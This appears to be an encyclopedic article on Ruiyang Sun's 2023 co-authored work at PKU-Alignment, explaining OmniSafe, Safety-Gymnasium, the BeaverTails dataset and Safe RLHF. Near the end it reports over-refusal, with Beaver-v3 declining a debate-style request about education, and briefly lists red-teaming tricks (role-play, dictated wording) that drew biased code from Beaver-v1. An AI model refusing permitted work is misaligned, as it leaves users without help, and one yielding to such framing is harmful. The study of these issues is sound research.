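# Ruiyang Sun, Safe RLHF and the BeaverTails dataset

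## Ruiyang Sun's published work and the safe reinforcement learning tools of 2023

Ruiyang Sun is a machine learning researcher who co-wrote five works in 2023, all by or with PKU-Alignment, Yaodong Yang's research group at Peking University. The best known describes Safe RLHF, a method for training a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the harmfulness of its answers under a limit. The idea of a limit comes from safe reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that has mostly dealt with robots. The group had been writing software for that field since late 2022.

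Author lists are the main evidence of Sun's part in this work. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which presented a software library in May 2023, names three core developers (Jiaming Ji, Jiayi Zhou and Borong Zhang) and lists Sun sixth of ten authors. The order is the same in the version published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in September 2024 (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). In July 2023, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) released a dataset of human judgements on the helpfulness and harmlessness of a language model's answers. Sun is eighth of ten authors on that paper, which has three equal first authors. The technical report on Baichuan 2, a family of open language models, followed in September 2023. The computer science bibliography dblp (*Ruiyang Sun*) lists the report's 55 authors alphabetically by given name, so Sun's position doesn't indicate how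 much Sun contributed.

Two papers followed in October. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented a set of simulated test environments and again listed Sun sixth of ten authors. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) lists its first four authors, Josef Dai, Xuehai Pan, Sun and Jiaming Ji, as equal contributors. It is the only one of the five papers that credits Sun as a lead contributor. BeaverTails and Safety-Gymnasium appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, and Safe RLHF at ICLR in 2024.

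A copy of OmniSafe's README on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists Sun as one of seven members of the group's safe reinforcement learning team. According to the library's changelog, as reproduced by Safety CLI, Sun fixed the "learn" function, which had failed to return a value.

No alignment paper by Sun dated after October 2023 was found. The CSAuthors page *Ruiyang Sun* lists papers up to 2025, but the later ones concern bridge measurement, the classification of urban regions and device-free localization, and appear to be by other people with the same name. The ACL Anthology's author page *Boxun Li* lists thirteen authors for PKU-SafeRLHF, the group's 2025 successor to BeaverTails, and Sun is not among them. Sun wrote all five of the 2023 works with others, so the views in them belong to their authors jointly.

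### Reward, cost and a limit

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, usually written π, gives each possible action a probability in each state. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time.

A single reward score is a poor way to guide an agent when there is something it must not do. The OmniSafe papers give the example of an autonomous car that prioritizes speed over safety. The designer could subtract points for every near miss, but would then have to guess how many points a near miss is worth against a kilometre of progress. If the penalty is too small, the car speeds, and if it is too large, the car stays parked. In safe reinforcement learning, the environment returns a cost separately from the reward, and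 the designer sets a limit on the cost.

The usual formal version is the constrained Markov decision process. As Ji and colleagues define it in the Safety-Gymnasium paper, it consists of:

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- the probability of moving from one state to another after each action;
- a reward function;
- one or more cost functions, each with its own threshold b;
- a distribution over starting states;
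- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later steps count for less.

Write J_R(π) for the total discounted reward that a policy π can expect, and J_C(π) for the total discounted cost. The problem is then:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

With several costs, the policy has to stay within every limit. Each limit applies to the expected cost. If b is 25, a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 200 in the tenth stays within the limit, because its average cost is 20.

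One way to solve the problem, which Safe RLHF uses, is to replace the limit with a penalty weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is never negative. The agent maximizes J_R − λ(J_C − b). After each change in the policy, training raises λ if the cost is over the limit and lowers it if the cost is under.

Suppose a robot has to choose one speed v. It earns a reward of 10v − v² and incurs a cost equal to v, with a limit of 3 on the cost. While λ is 0, the cost has no effect, so the robot picks a speed of 5, where the reward peaks at 25. The cost is then 2 over the limit, so λ rises by 2 (with a step size of 1). The best speed for any λ is (10 − λ)/2, so the robot slows to 4. The cost is still 1 too high, so λ rises to 3 and the speed falls to 3.5. In the next step, λ rises to 3.5 and the speed falls to 3.25. The sequence settles at λ = 4 and a speed of 3, with a reward of 21.

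Nobody had to know beforehand that 4 was the right weight. If a designer had fixed the weight at 2, the robot would have kept running at 4, over the limit. At a fixed weight of 6, it would have moved at only 2 and earned a reward of 16.

But the step size matters. With steps three times as large, the speed goes 5, 2, 3.5, 2.75, swinging above and below the limit before it settles. The benchmark results below show similar swings in real training runs.

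### Rewards from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgement to train a language model because the quality of an answer can't be measured directly, as the distance a simulated robot walks can. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many of these comparisons to score any answer. The language model then trains as a policy, with the prompt as the state, the answer as the action and the reward model's score as the reward. The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves the policy through many small updates and clips each one so that the policy can't change much in a single step.

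Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. Most work in the field, Dai and colleagues included, uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If answer A has the score R(A) and answer B the score R(B), the probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's actual choice. The loss is about 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 higher than the other, but about 1.31 if it scores 1 lower, so the correction is stronger in the second case.

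The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave every probability unchanged. A reward model can therefore rank answers, but it has no natural point at which an answer becomes acceptable. This hardly matters for helpfulness, but a constraint needs a fixed point to define its limit. The Safe RLHF cost model gets that point from an additional kind of human label.

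### OmniSafe

RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / omnisafe* dates the OmniSafe code repository to 19 November 2022. The obvious starting point for work on safe reinforcement learning was then OpenAI's "safety starter agents", released in 2019 with four algorithms written for the first version of the TensorFlow library. Ji and colleagues write in the OmniSafe preprint that OpenAI had not updated the code since, and that this version of TensorFlow had long been obsolete. The algorithms draw on constrained optimization and control theory, which makes them awkward to write from scratch.

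OmniSafe addresses this with two layers of code between an algorithm and its environment. The Wrapper handles the environment's peculiarities, for instance by rescaling actions or resetting an episode when it ends. The Adapter gives every algorithm the same interface, whether the experience comes from a live simulation, a learned model of the world or a stored dataset. Data flow in a loop from the environments through the Wrapper and Adapter to the learner, then back through another wrapper that translates the model's output into an action. Several of these loops can run in parallel and pool what they learn.

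The Adapter can also change the problem. In the Sauté formulation, for example, the agent's state includes its remaining safety budget. A researcher can move an algorithm from the ordinary constrained problem to this one by replacing the Adapter and changing almost nothing else. This is convenient, though the convenience is hard to measure and the papers include no measurement of it.

The preprint lists 33 algorithms, which differ in where their experience comes from and how they enforce the cost limit. On-policy algorithms learn only from what the current policy has just done, off-policy ones reuse older experience, model-based ones learn to predict the environment and use the predictions to plan, and offline ones work from a fixed dataset. To enforce the limit, many add a Lagrange multiplier to a standard algorithm, as PPO-Lag does with PPO. Others, such as constrained policy optimization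 (CPO), solve a small constrained problem at every update, and a few add a penalty function. The early-termination algorithms end the episode when the cost passes the threshold, which is why some of them have an average cost of exactly 25.00 in the results.

The figure of 33 is somewhat too high, because two of the model-based algorithms in the preprint's list, LA-MBDA and SMBPO, are still unchecked in the later README's checklist of implemented algorithms.

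To check its basic implementations, the OmniSafe team compared its versions of seven ordinary algorithms, which have no cost limit, with those in two established libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. The tests used six simulated bodies that earn reward for moving. With PPO on the four-legged Ant, OmniSafe averaged 4,296 points, Tianshou 2,607 and Stable-Baselines3 1,781. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, also with PPO, OmniSafe came last with 3,507, against 6,299 for Tianshou and 5,075 for Stable-Baselines3. OmniSafe's PPO had the highest mean on four of the six bodies, though its lead on one of them, Walker2d, was very small (3,806 to Tianshou's 3,748).

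Stable-Baselines3 used settings tuned for each body, while OmniSafe used the same settings throughout, which makes OmniSafe's wins more impressive and its losses easier to excuse. But results varied widely between runs. Tianshou's 2,607 on the Ant, for example, had a standard deviation of 1,416. The comparison is good evidence that OmniSafe's basic algorithms work about as well as those in other libraries, which is what a library needs, but weak evidence that they work better.

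### Safety-Gymnasium and SafePO

OpenAI had also published a suite of tasks for testing algorithms in 2019, called Safety Gym. It had become outdated in the same way, because it relied on a Python interface to the MuJoCo physics simulator that lost support after 2021. Safety-Gymnasium works with MuJoCo directly and adds new tasks to the old ones.

Its single-agent part has five main robots. Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo come from Safety Gym, and Racecar and Ant are new. In the Goal task the robot drives to a series of target positions, in Push it moves a box to them, and in Button it touches the lit button. Circle rewards motion along a circular path, in Run the robot crosses the map, and Velocity rewards walking or running forward.

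The agent incurs a cost when it enters a hazard zone, touches a pillar or displaces a fragile vase. Some obstacles, called "gremlins", move. In Velocity, the agent gets a reward for going faster but incurs a cost for going too fast. In a separate family of tasks, two robotic hands throw and catch a ball. One joint of the forefinger can bend 20 degrees either way, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 at every step where that joint bends more than 10 degrees. In some other tasks the agent sees only camera images, and in others several agents each control a part of one body.

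SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, came out with the environments. The same group also published OmniSafe that year, but the two libraries are designed differently. OmniSafe spreads an algorithm over shared layers, which suits people who want to build on it, while SafePO keeps each algorithm in its own file, so a reader can follow it from top to bottom and compare it with the original paper.

Ji and colleagues ran the 16 algorithms over 54 environments. Their main result is from the six velocity tasks, where PPO-Lag had 98% lower cost and 45% lower reward than plain PPO, which does not take cost into account. On average, PPO's cost was about 30 times the permitted limit, and PPO-Lag's was about half the limit. Much of the lost reward was unavoidable, because these tasks reward speed and the limit restricts it. The other constrained algorithms lost similar amounts of reward.

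Every constrained algorithm stayed within the cost limit on average across the six velocity tasks, but some exceeded it on individual tasks. PPO-Lag finished 11% over the limit on the Swimmer body, and TRPO-Lag, a closely related algorithm, had more than twice the permitted cost on the Humanoid.

Results were much worse on the navigation tasks, where the layout changes at random. When the Car had to press buttons, PPO-Lag kept its cost below half the permitted limit, but it was safe only because it achieved almost nothing, earning 1% of PPO's reward. With the Racecar, its reward was slightly below zero and its cost was nearly twice the limit. Language models can also be safe but useless if they refuse to answer, a danger Dai and colleagues name at the outset.

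In the benchmark, algorithms with a Lagrange multiplier also swung around the limit more than those that solve a constrained problem at each step. PPO-Lag spent more of its training far above and far below the limit than CPO did. A version of PPO that sets the multiplier with a PID controller, a technique from control engineering, earned similar reward and entered the unsafe range less often. The controller uses the accumulated error and its trend as well as the present error. Safe RLHF, published in the same month, uses a Lagrange multiplier.

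All of this work was done in simulation. The Safety-Gymnasium paper acknowledges that the results may not transfer well to real safety-critical systems, and that the suite leaves out constraints that concern people, such as those in human-machine collaboration. A program can check whether an agent has entered a hazard zone, but whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, so the group had to pay people to judge answers before it could put a limit on harm.

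### Use and upkeep in 2025 and 2026

OmniSafe's README lists six papers from 2023 and 2024 that used it for their algorithms or experiments, including papers at NeurIPS, ICLR and AAAI. Development has since stopped or nearly stopped. OpenTrain, a site that tracks the code behind research papers, dates the last change to 17 March 2025. In June 2026, when the project had 1,128 stars on GitHub, OpenTrain labelled it "stale" but still recommended it as the best available implementation for a 2024 paper on balancing reward and safety.

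Safety CLI's *Safety-gymnasium* lists version 1.2.1, released on 24 August 2023, as the latest version of the Safety-Gymnasium package, and the README copied at Ecosyste.ms warns that the software does not support Python 3.11. A mirrored GitHub listing, *safe policy optimization*, shows that the repository was updated on 4 December 2025 but does not describe what changed. Anyone who starts a project on either tool now will probably need to make some repairs.

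The ideas have lasted better than the code. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) cites both OmniSafe and Safe RLHF, though a citation does not show that anyone ran the software. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a theoretical paper from April 2026, is better evidence that the ideas have lasted. It recasts Safe RLHF as a constrained Markov decision process with no fixed end, because people may go on talking to a model indefinitely. Its two algorithms do not need a fitted reward model and are proven to converge on the best policy at a known rate. According to the paper, earlier approaches of this kind had "only been validated empirically".

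## The BeaverTails dataset: separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

BeaverTails consists of questions that invite harmful answers, a language model's answers to them, and human judgements of those answers. Annotators ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Ji and colleagues believed no earlier dataset had separated these two judgements.

### How the group made the data

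The questions come from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The group drew more than 28,000 prompts from two public collections, one by Anthropic and one built to test Chinese language models. It kept only the first question of each conversation and added context where a question was too short to make sense. The average prompt is about 14 words long.

The answers come from Alpaca-7B, a small model that Stanford researchers made by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. The group generated several answers to each question at a high "temperature", a setting that makes word choice more random, so that the answers would differ. Alpaca-7B often gives both harmless and harmful answers to the same question, and Dai and colleagues later gave this as a reason for choosing it as their starting model.

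A contractor, AIJet Data, hired the annotators. About 200 people applied and 70 passed the entrance test, which required matching the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. They worked full-time for an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, about 2 to 2.6 times Beijing's minimum wage.

At first, annotators judged safety and ranked the answers in a single step, and the researchers rejected every batch for two weeks. People disagreed about whether a wrong answer is a harmful one, and about how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. The researchers then split the task into two stages, which raised agreement in their quality checks by about 15%. Over two months, the annotators' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to around 90%, the level a batch needed to pass.

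In the first stage, the annotator reads a question and its answer together and checks them against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, theft, privacy violation, drugs and weapons, self-harm and child abuse. The annotator labels the pair safe only if it poses no risk in any category. Under the guidelines, an error in an answer counts as unsafe only if it bears on personal safety, the law or morality. For example, an answer that wrongly places a Ukrainian presidential election on 6 January 2021 is safe, but one that approves of eating 4,000 milligrams of salt is unsafe.

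In the second stage, the annotator sees several answers to one question, with their safety labels, and ranks them twice. For helpfulness, the annotator ignores law and morality and judges only how well each answer does what the questioner asked. For harmlessness, the annotator puts the safest answer first. A bare refusal is safe but ranks below an answer that adds advice, facts or a legal warning.

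Dai and colleagues use the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer. Answer A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while answer B complies with a full, well-organized reply. B is more helpful because it does what the user asked, but A is more harmless. A is labeled "safe" and B "unsafe". With a single ranking, each annotator would have to weigh helpfulness against harm, and they would not all do so the same way. Separate preferences leave that decision to the people who train the model.

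A safe answer must rank above an unsafe one on harmlessness, and under the guidelines any other order is a logical error. The harmlessness ranking therefore adds information only when two answers have the same label, for instance when both are unsafe but one contains usable instructions. Safe RLHF also uses the labels to set the cost model's zero point.

The group first released BeaverTails-30k, with 30,207 question-answer pairs, and then BeaverTails-330k. The larger release has 99,734 different question-answer pairs from 16,851 prompts. An average of 3.34 people labelled each pair, giving 333,963 labels, of which 55.36% are "unsafe". The larger release also has 361,903 comparisons for helpfulness and as many for harmlessness.

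### Judging the question and answer together

Most moderation tools of the time scored each piece of text for toxicity. A chatbot that uses such a tool blocks many questions because they sound harmful, even when a good answer would do no harm. Ji and colleagues proposed "QA moderation", which rates a question and its answer as a pair. The pair is safe if the answer removes the risk that the question raises. For example, "How can I steal from a grocery store?" is a harmful question, but the pair is safe if the answer is that theft is illegal and has serious consequences. If a pair is unsafe, the system can generate another answer instead of turning the user away.

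The group trained a moderation model on the safety labels and tested it on answers to 140 red-team prompts, ten for each category of harm. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, Alpaca-13B, Vicuna-7B and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Human annotators, GPT-4 and the moderation model each judged whether the answers were safe. Both Alpaca models gave a low share of safe answers, while Vicuna-7B was about as safe as gpt-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 agreed with the humans more often than the moderation model did. The judges disagreed more about the Alpaca models' answers than about those of the two safer models, so unsafe answers seem harder to judge.

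Existing tools did poorly on the same answers. Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, reacted to explicit words even in harmless replies and gave low scores to Alpaca answers about terrorism that all three judges considered harmful. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged none of the Alpaca models' answers on terrorism, privacy or drugs, though the judges unanimously flagged at least half of them. In the sexual content category, it flagged one of gpt-3.5-turbo's ten answers and two of Vicuna-7B's ten, all of which the judges considered safe. With only ten prompts per category, the test is too small to rank the tools category by category, but it shows that scoring words differs from judging whether an exchange is harmful.

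### Do separate labels work better?

Ji and colleagues say they separated the labels because annotators should agree more when they judge one thing at a time, and models should learn more from the resulting labels.

The best evidence on agreement comes from the Safe RLHF paper, in which Dai and colleagues also had annotators rank the answers from the first round of training by one combined preference. Annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness, but only 61.65% on the combined ranking. The share of work that passed the researchers' inspection fell from at least 90% to below 80%. One objection is that the annotators had spent months learning to keep the two measures apart, so some of the drop may reflect an unfamiliar task.

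BeaverTails-330k complicates this result. Its annotators also ranked answers separately on each measure, but they agreed only 62.39% of the time on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, no better than the combined ranking in the Safe RLHF paper. These rates are not far above the 50% expected if two people chose between two answers at random. Agreement on the safety label was much higher, at 81.68%.

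The two papers probably measured agreement on different data. The BeaverTails paper's reward model, trained on BeaverTails-30k, has the same accuracy as the one from the first round of Safe RLHF, 78.13%, which suggests that both were trained on the same comparisons. If so, the higher agreement rates come from the small, early dataset, and agreement fell as the group expanded it. Separate labels may still be easier to agree on than a combined one, but they did not guarantee high agreement on the larger dataset.

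To test whether models learn more from separate labels, the BeaverTails team trained Alpaca-7B in several ways and had GPT-4 compare each result with the original model. With separate labels, the trained model won 85.57% of comparisons on helpfulness and 82.57% on harmlessness. With a combined ranking, it won 65.07% and 68.64%. But the first model was trained with Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight on harm during training, and the second with PPO and reward shaping, which keeps the weight fixed. The difference in win rates could therefore come from the labels, the training method or both.

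Another comparison in the same experiment kept the training method but replaced the cost model, which learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, with 14 classifiers, one for each harm category. The better of two such versions had win rates of 74.00% on helpfulness and 64.50% on harmlessness. This is fairly good evidence that ranking answers by harm adds something beyond sorting them into categories, but the comparison doesn't test whether helpfulness needs its own ranking.

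An outside check supports labelling helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), mainly an audit of Anthropic's preference data, ran a classifier over the harmless answers in BeaverTails and found that 19% were unhelpful. A model that learned only to produce "safe" answers would therefore have many unhelpful examples to copy. The audit reverses the dataset's proportions, reporting 55% of answers as harmless where Ji and colleagues report 55.36% as unsafe, so the 19% is best treated as approximate.

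### Limits and label errors

The annotators had similar cultural backgrounds. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this may narrow the preferences in the data, and they planned to recruit more widely through international platforms such as Amazon MTurk. The annotation guidelines, which influence any model trained on BeaverTails, also contain judgements that people elsewhere might not share. They list encouraging users to join demonstrations under violence and incitement, and they treat strong opinions on political questions as unsafe.

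The 14 categories overlap. "Discrimination" and "hate speech", for example, have a correlation of 0.408. Child abuse and animal abuse have few examples, and the categories may miss some kinds of harm. Because every answer came from Alpaca-7B, the data also reflect the mistakes of a weak model from early 2023.

Wrong labels matter most when they mark a harmful exchange as safe. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) independently audited several safety datasets, including BeaverTails. They warn that a model fine-tuned on such mislabeled examples may become harmful.

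Some of the variation is disagreement over what is safe, with no clear error to correct. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) had several language models label BeaverTails and found that any two of them disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples. Because earlier research had found that people disagree more than models do on such tasks, the study estimates that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if the group hired new annotators, which is 10% to 20% of the 30,000-pair release. Human annotators of BeaverTails-330k also disagreed on the safety label about 18% of the time.

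### PKU-SafeRLHF, the successor

The group released a larger project, PKU-SafeRLHF, in June 2024, and Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) presented it at the ACL conference. Sun is not an author of the paper and is connected to it only through earlier work on BeaverTails and Safe RLHF, which the paper calls its "sibling projects". The README of the Safe RLHF code, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, describes the June 2024 data as version 1.0, following an "initial beta version".

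*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes 265,000 question-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts, labelled with 19 categories of harm, and 166,800 preferences. The preference figure is exactly double the 83,400 rows that PKU-Alignment lists for the main dataset, so it seems to count some items twice. Language models wrote most of the prompts, and the answers came from three versions of Alpaca built on successive generations of Llama.

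Each unsafe pair also has one of three severity levels, all of which BeaverTails labeled the same way. Minor harm needs no outside help, moderate harm requires help from the authorities or professionals, and severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair. For privacy, revealing a friend's contact details is minor, leaking someone's health records is moderate, and a breach that exposes millions of people is severe.

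The group also changed the labeling process by having GPT-4 suggest and explain labels before 28 annotators made the final decisions. GPT-4 also did the first round of quality checks, because human inspectors had become the bottleneck in BeaverTails. Annotators and researchers agreed 83.8% of the time under this system. Ji and colleagues credit it with greater consistency, but people who have read the same suggestion are more likely to agree whether or not it is right.

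A moderation model trained on the new labels classified pairs as safe or unsafe with 93% accuracy, while Meta's Llama Guard 2 reached 88%. The comparison probably favours the group's model because it was trained on the dataset's own definitions.

PKU-SafeRLHF includes both separate and combined preferences on helpfulness and harmlessness for the same answers, which allows a better test of separating the two than the one in 2023. The table shows how often each trained model beat the model it started from, first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness.

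| Starting model | BeaverTails, separate | PKU-SafeRLHF, combined | PKU-SafeRLHF, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (Llama 1) | 76.8% / 83.7% | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
| Alpaca (Llama 2) | 78.7% / 63.8% | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca (Llama 3) | 74.9% / 77.1% | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

Separate preferences did better every time, but by much less than in 2023. On the new data, the advantage was 3 to 6 points on helpfulness and 0.4 to 6 on harmlessness. The training method differed here too, with ordinary RLHF used for the combined preferences and Safe RLHF for the separate ones, so even these smaller gaps may not be due to the labels alone.

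Combined preferences from the new dataset also beat separate preferences from BeaverTails on all six measures. Better prompts, answers and annotation seem to have mattered more than separating helpfulness from harmlessness. Much of the 2023 gap may therefore have come from poor combined labels, which fits the low inspection scores Dai and colleagues reported for them.

### Who uses the data

Researchers were still using BeaverTails in 2026, often for its safety labels and paired answers. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026), a September paper on correcting harmful answers, takes BeaverTails prompts that have both a safe and an unsafe answer and uses the unsafe answer as the text to repair and the safe one as the correction. It does the same with the group's Safe RLHF data. The paper then relabels all the data because its definition of harm differs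 from the group's. Its method does not need the separate helpfulness and harmlessness rankings.

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), a paper on keeping models safe during fine-tuning, also uses BeaverTails and describes the 700 safety evaluation prompts that come with it. The dataset *Data for: Evol-Preference* (2025) extends BeaverTails for training models to be both useful and harmless, which is closer to the original purpose.

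The most prominent reported user is Meta. The Peking University group announced in April 2024, the month Llama 3 came out, that Meta had "recognized" BeaverTails, and has claimed that Meta used it for Llama 3. No Meta document confirming this was found. The closest evidence is the model card for Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, as reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. According to the card, the English training data consist of Llama 2 and Llama 3 answers to prompts from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset. BeaverTails also took prompts from Anthropic's data, but this overlap does not show that Meta used the group's answers or labels. The non-commercial licence on BeaverTails would also have been an obstacle to using it in a commercial model without separate permission.

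## Safe RLHF: harmlessness as a constraint in training

Safe RLHF turns the two BeaverTails rankings into two scores, one for helpfulness and one for harm. It then trains a language model to raise the first score while keeping the second under a limit. Dai and colleagues believed they were the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF.

### The reward model and the cost model

Both scores come from networks that start as copies of LLaMA-7B, the base model for Alpaca-7B. The researchers replaced the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number.

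The reward model learns only from the helpfulness rankings, with the Bradley-Terry loss. Ji and colleagues found no significant correlation between an answer's reward and its safety label, so training on this reward alone would do little to discourage harmful answers.

The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, except that the more harmful answer should get the higher score. Rankings fix only the gaps between scores, so the loss has a second part that uses the safety labels. Let s be +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe, and let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). For a pair in which answer A is more harmful than answer B, the loss is:

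−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A · C(A)) − log σ(s_B · C(B))

If both answers are unsafe and the model gives them costs of 3 and 1, the loss is about 0.49. If it instead gives them −1 and −3, the gap is still 2 and the ranking is still right, but the loss is about 4.49 because both scores are now on the safe side of zero. Training therefore pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

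Dai and colleagues explain the extra terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer whose cost is 0, the boundary between safe and unsafe. Unsafe answers are more harmful than this one, and safe answers are less harmful. The safety label already gives the result of each comparison, so nobody has to write the imaginary answer.

In the first round of training, the cost model gave 95.62% of test answers a score on the correct side of zero. This fell to 84.54% in the second round and was 85.88% in the third, perhaps because the remaining harmful answers were harder to detect. The later cost models therefore misclassified roughly one test answer in seven, and Safe RLHF limits their scores rather than harm itself.

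### From every answer to the average answer

Dai and colleagues first write down the constraint they would like to have. The language model should earn the highest possible average reward, subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y it might give. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer, so they replace this with a limit on the average:

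maximize E[R(y, x)] subject to E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

The average cost must be at most −d, so a larger margin d makes the limit stricter. The researchers set d to 0 in the first round and 3 in the other two.

A constraint on the average cost still allows some harmful answers. Four answers with costs of −3, −3, −3 and +6 average −0.75, so they pass with d = 0 even though one of them is harmful. They fail with d = 3, but costs of −6, −6, −6 and +6 average exactly −3 and pass. A larger margin d should make harmful answers rarer, but it can't exclude them as long as very safe answers can offset them.

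Averaging makes more sense for some robots. If the constraint limits time spent in a hazard zone, less time there in one episode makes up for more in another. But when a chatbot gives someone instructions for a weapon, unusually careful refusals to three other people don't make up for it.

### How the multiplier moves

Training alternates between two updates. In the first, the language model answers a batch of prompts, the two networks score the answers, and PPO adjusts the language model to increase

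(R − λC) / (1 + λ)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Dividing by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing along with the penalty. When λ is 1, reward and cost each have half the weight, and when λ is 4, cost has four-fifths.

The second update changes λ itself:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost + d)

Here α is a step size, and the average cost is a moving average over recent batches. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero.

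This rule differs from the one in the robot example, where λ moved by a fixed multiple of the excess cost. With α at 0.04, its value in the last two rounds, an excess of 2 raises λ from 1 to about 1.08. If λ is 4, the same excess raises it to about 5.5, but if λ has fallen to 0.1, the increase is less than 1%. The penalty therefore grows quickly once it is high, and recovers slowly after the model has been safe for a long time.

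Two further terms keep the language model from drifting too far. One penalizes it for giving words very different probabilities from those of a frozen copy made at the start of the round. The other continues ordinary training on the Alpaca instruction data, which Dai and colleagues used because they had no access to LLaMA's original training data.

### Three rounds of training

The experiment started with a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, the current model answered a set of prompts, annotators judged the answers, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before running reinforcement learning.

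The data changed as the model improved. Dai and colleagues report that both answers were unsafe in 13,687 of 31,335 pairs in the first round, but in only 1,973 of 33,300 in the third, when the answers came from Beaver-v2. Because a safer model produces fewer unsafe answers for the cost model to learn from, the researchers also red-teamed the model from the second round on. They added 464 prompts meant to elicit unsafe answers in that round and 636 in the third.

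Some attacks used role-play, and others asked for the advantages of something harmful or dictated the wording of the answer. Beaver-v1, for instance, wrote a Python program that used race to decide whether someone was a good government official, although it gave no harmful answer when asked directly for such a judgement. Beaver-v3 refused to write the program.

On the researchers' evaluation set, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. People also compared the models' answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Beaver-v3 scored 363.86 points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 237.98 higher on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps mean people would prefer Beaver-v3's answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. When GPT-4 judged the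 same comparison, the gains were 244.91 for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness.

The drop in harmful answers is too large to be sampling error, but the test closely resembled the training. The researchers wrote some of the evaluation prompts for the 14 harm categories, held out others from public datasets, and took the rest from red-teaming, using a tenth of the prompts from each round. The project's own annotators judged the answers. Because the prompts focus on harm, the helpfulness score is also weak evidence of how well Beaver-v3 would summarize a report or fix a program.

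One red-teaming example suggests that training for harmlessness can make a model less useful. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 listed some, which Dai and colleagues count as a successful attack. Beaver-v3 declined and argued for open access instead, which would have been less useful to a student preparing for a debate.

### What a moving multiplier adds

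At any moment in training, λ acts like a fixed weight on the cost. To test whether adjusting λ during training helps, Dai and colleagues also trained models by reward shaping, with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They used GPT-4 to compare each model with Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

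In theory, a fixed weight could work just as well. The robot in the earlier example would have settled at the same speed if its designer had known to set the weight at 4. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* relies on a general form of this result. If some policy stays strictly within the limit, and the model can represent any policy, then with the right multiplier the penalized problem has the same best value as the constrained one.

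The clearest benefit is that the multiplier finds a suitable weight in one run, while reward shaping needs a separate run for each weight tried. The designer chooses a limit on harm and doesn't have to decide how much helpfulness a unit of harm is worth. This saves only some of the work, because someone still has to choose d, α and the starting value of λ, and the researchers changed all three between rounds.

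A moving weight may also lead to a better model, since it can be high while the model is still unsafe and fall later. Real training takes a limited number of small steps and may never reach the theoretical optimum, so the path it takes could affect the result. The experiment doesn't settle this, because it tested only seven weights, with wide gaps between them, including everything between 2 and 5. A more direct test would fix the weight at the average value of λ during the Safe RLHF run and see whether the advantage disappeared.

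### Classifiers in place of the cost model

Dai and colleagues tried replacing the cost model with an ordinary safety classifier, using its raw output as the cost. Harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. A classifier learns whether an answer is safe, but it has no rankings to teach it that one unsafe answer is worse than another. The language model needs that information while most of its answers are still unsafe.

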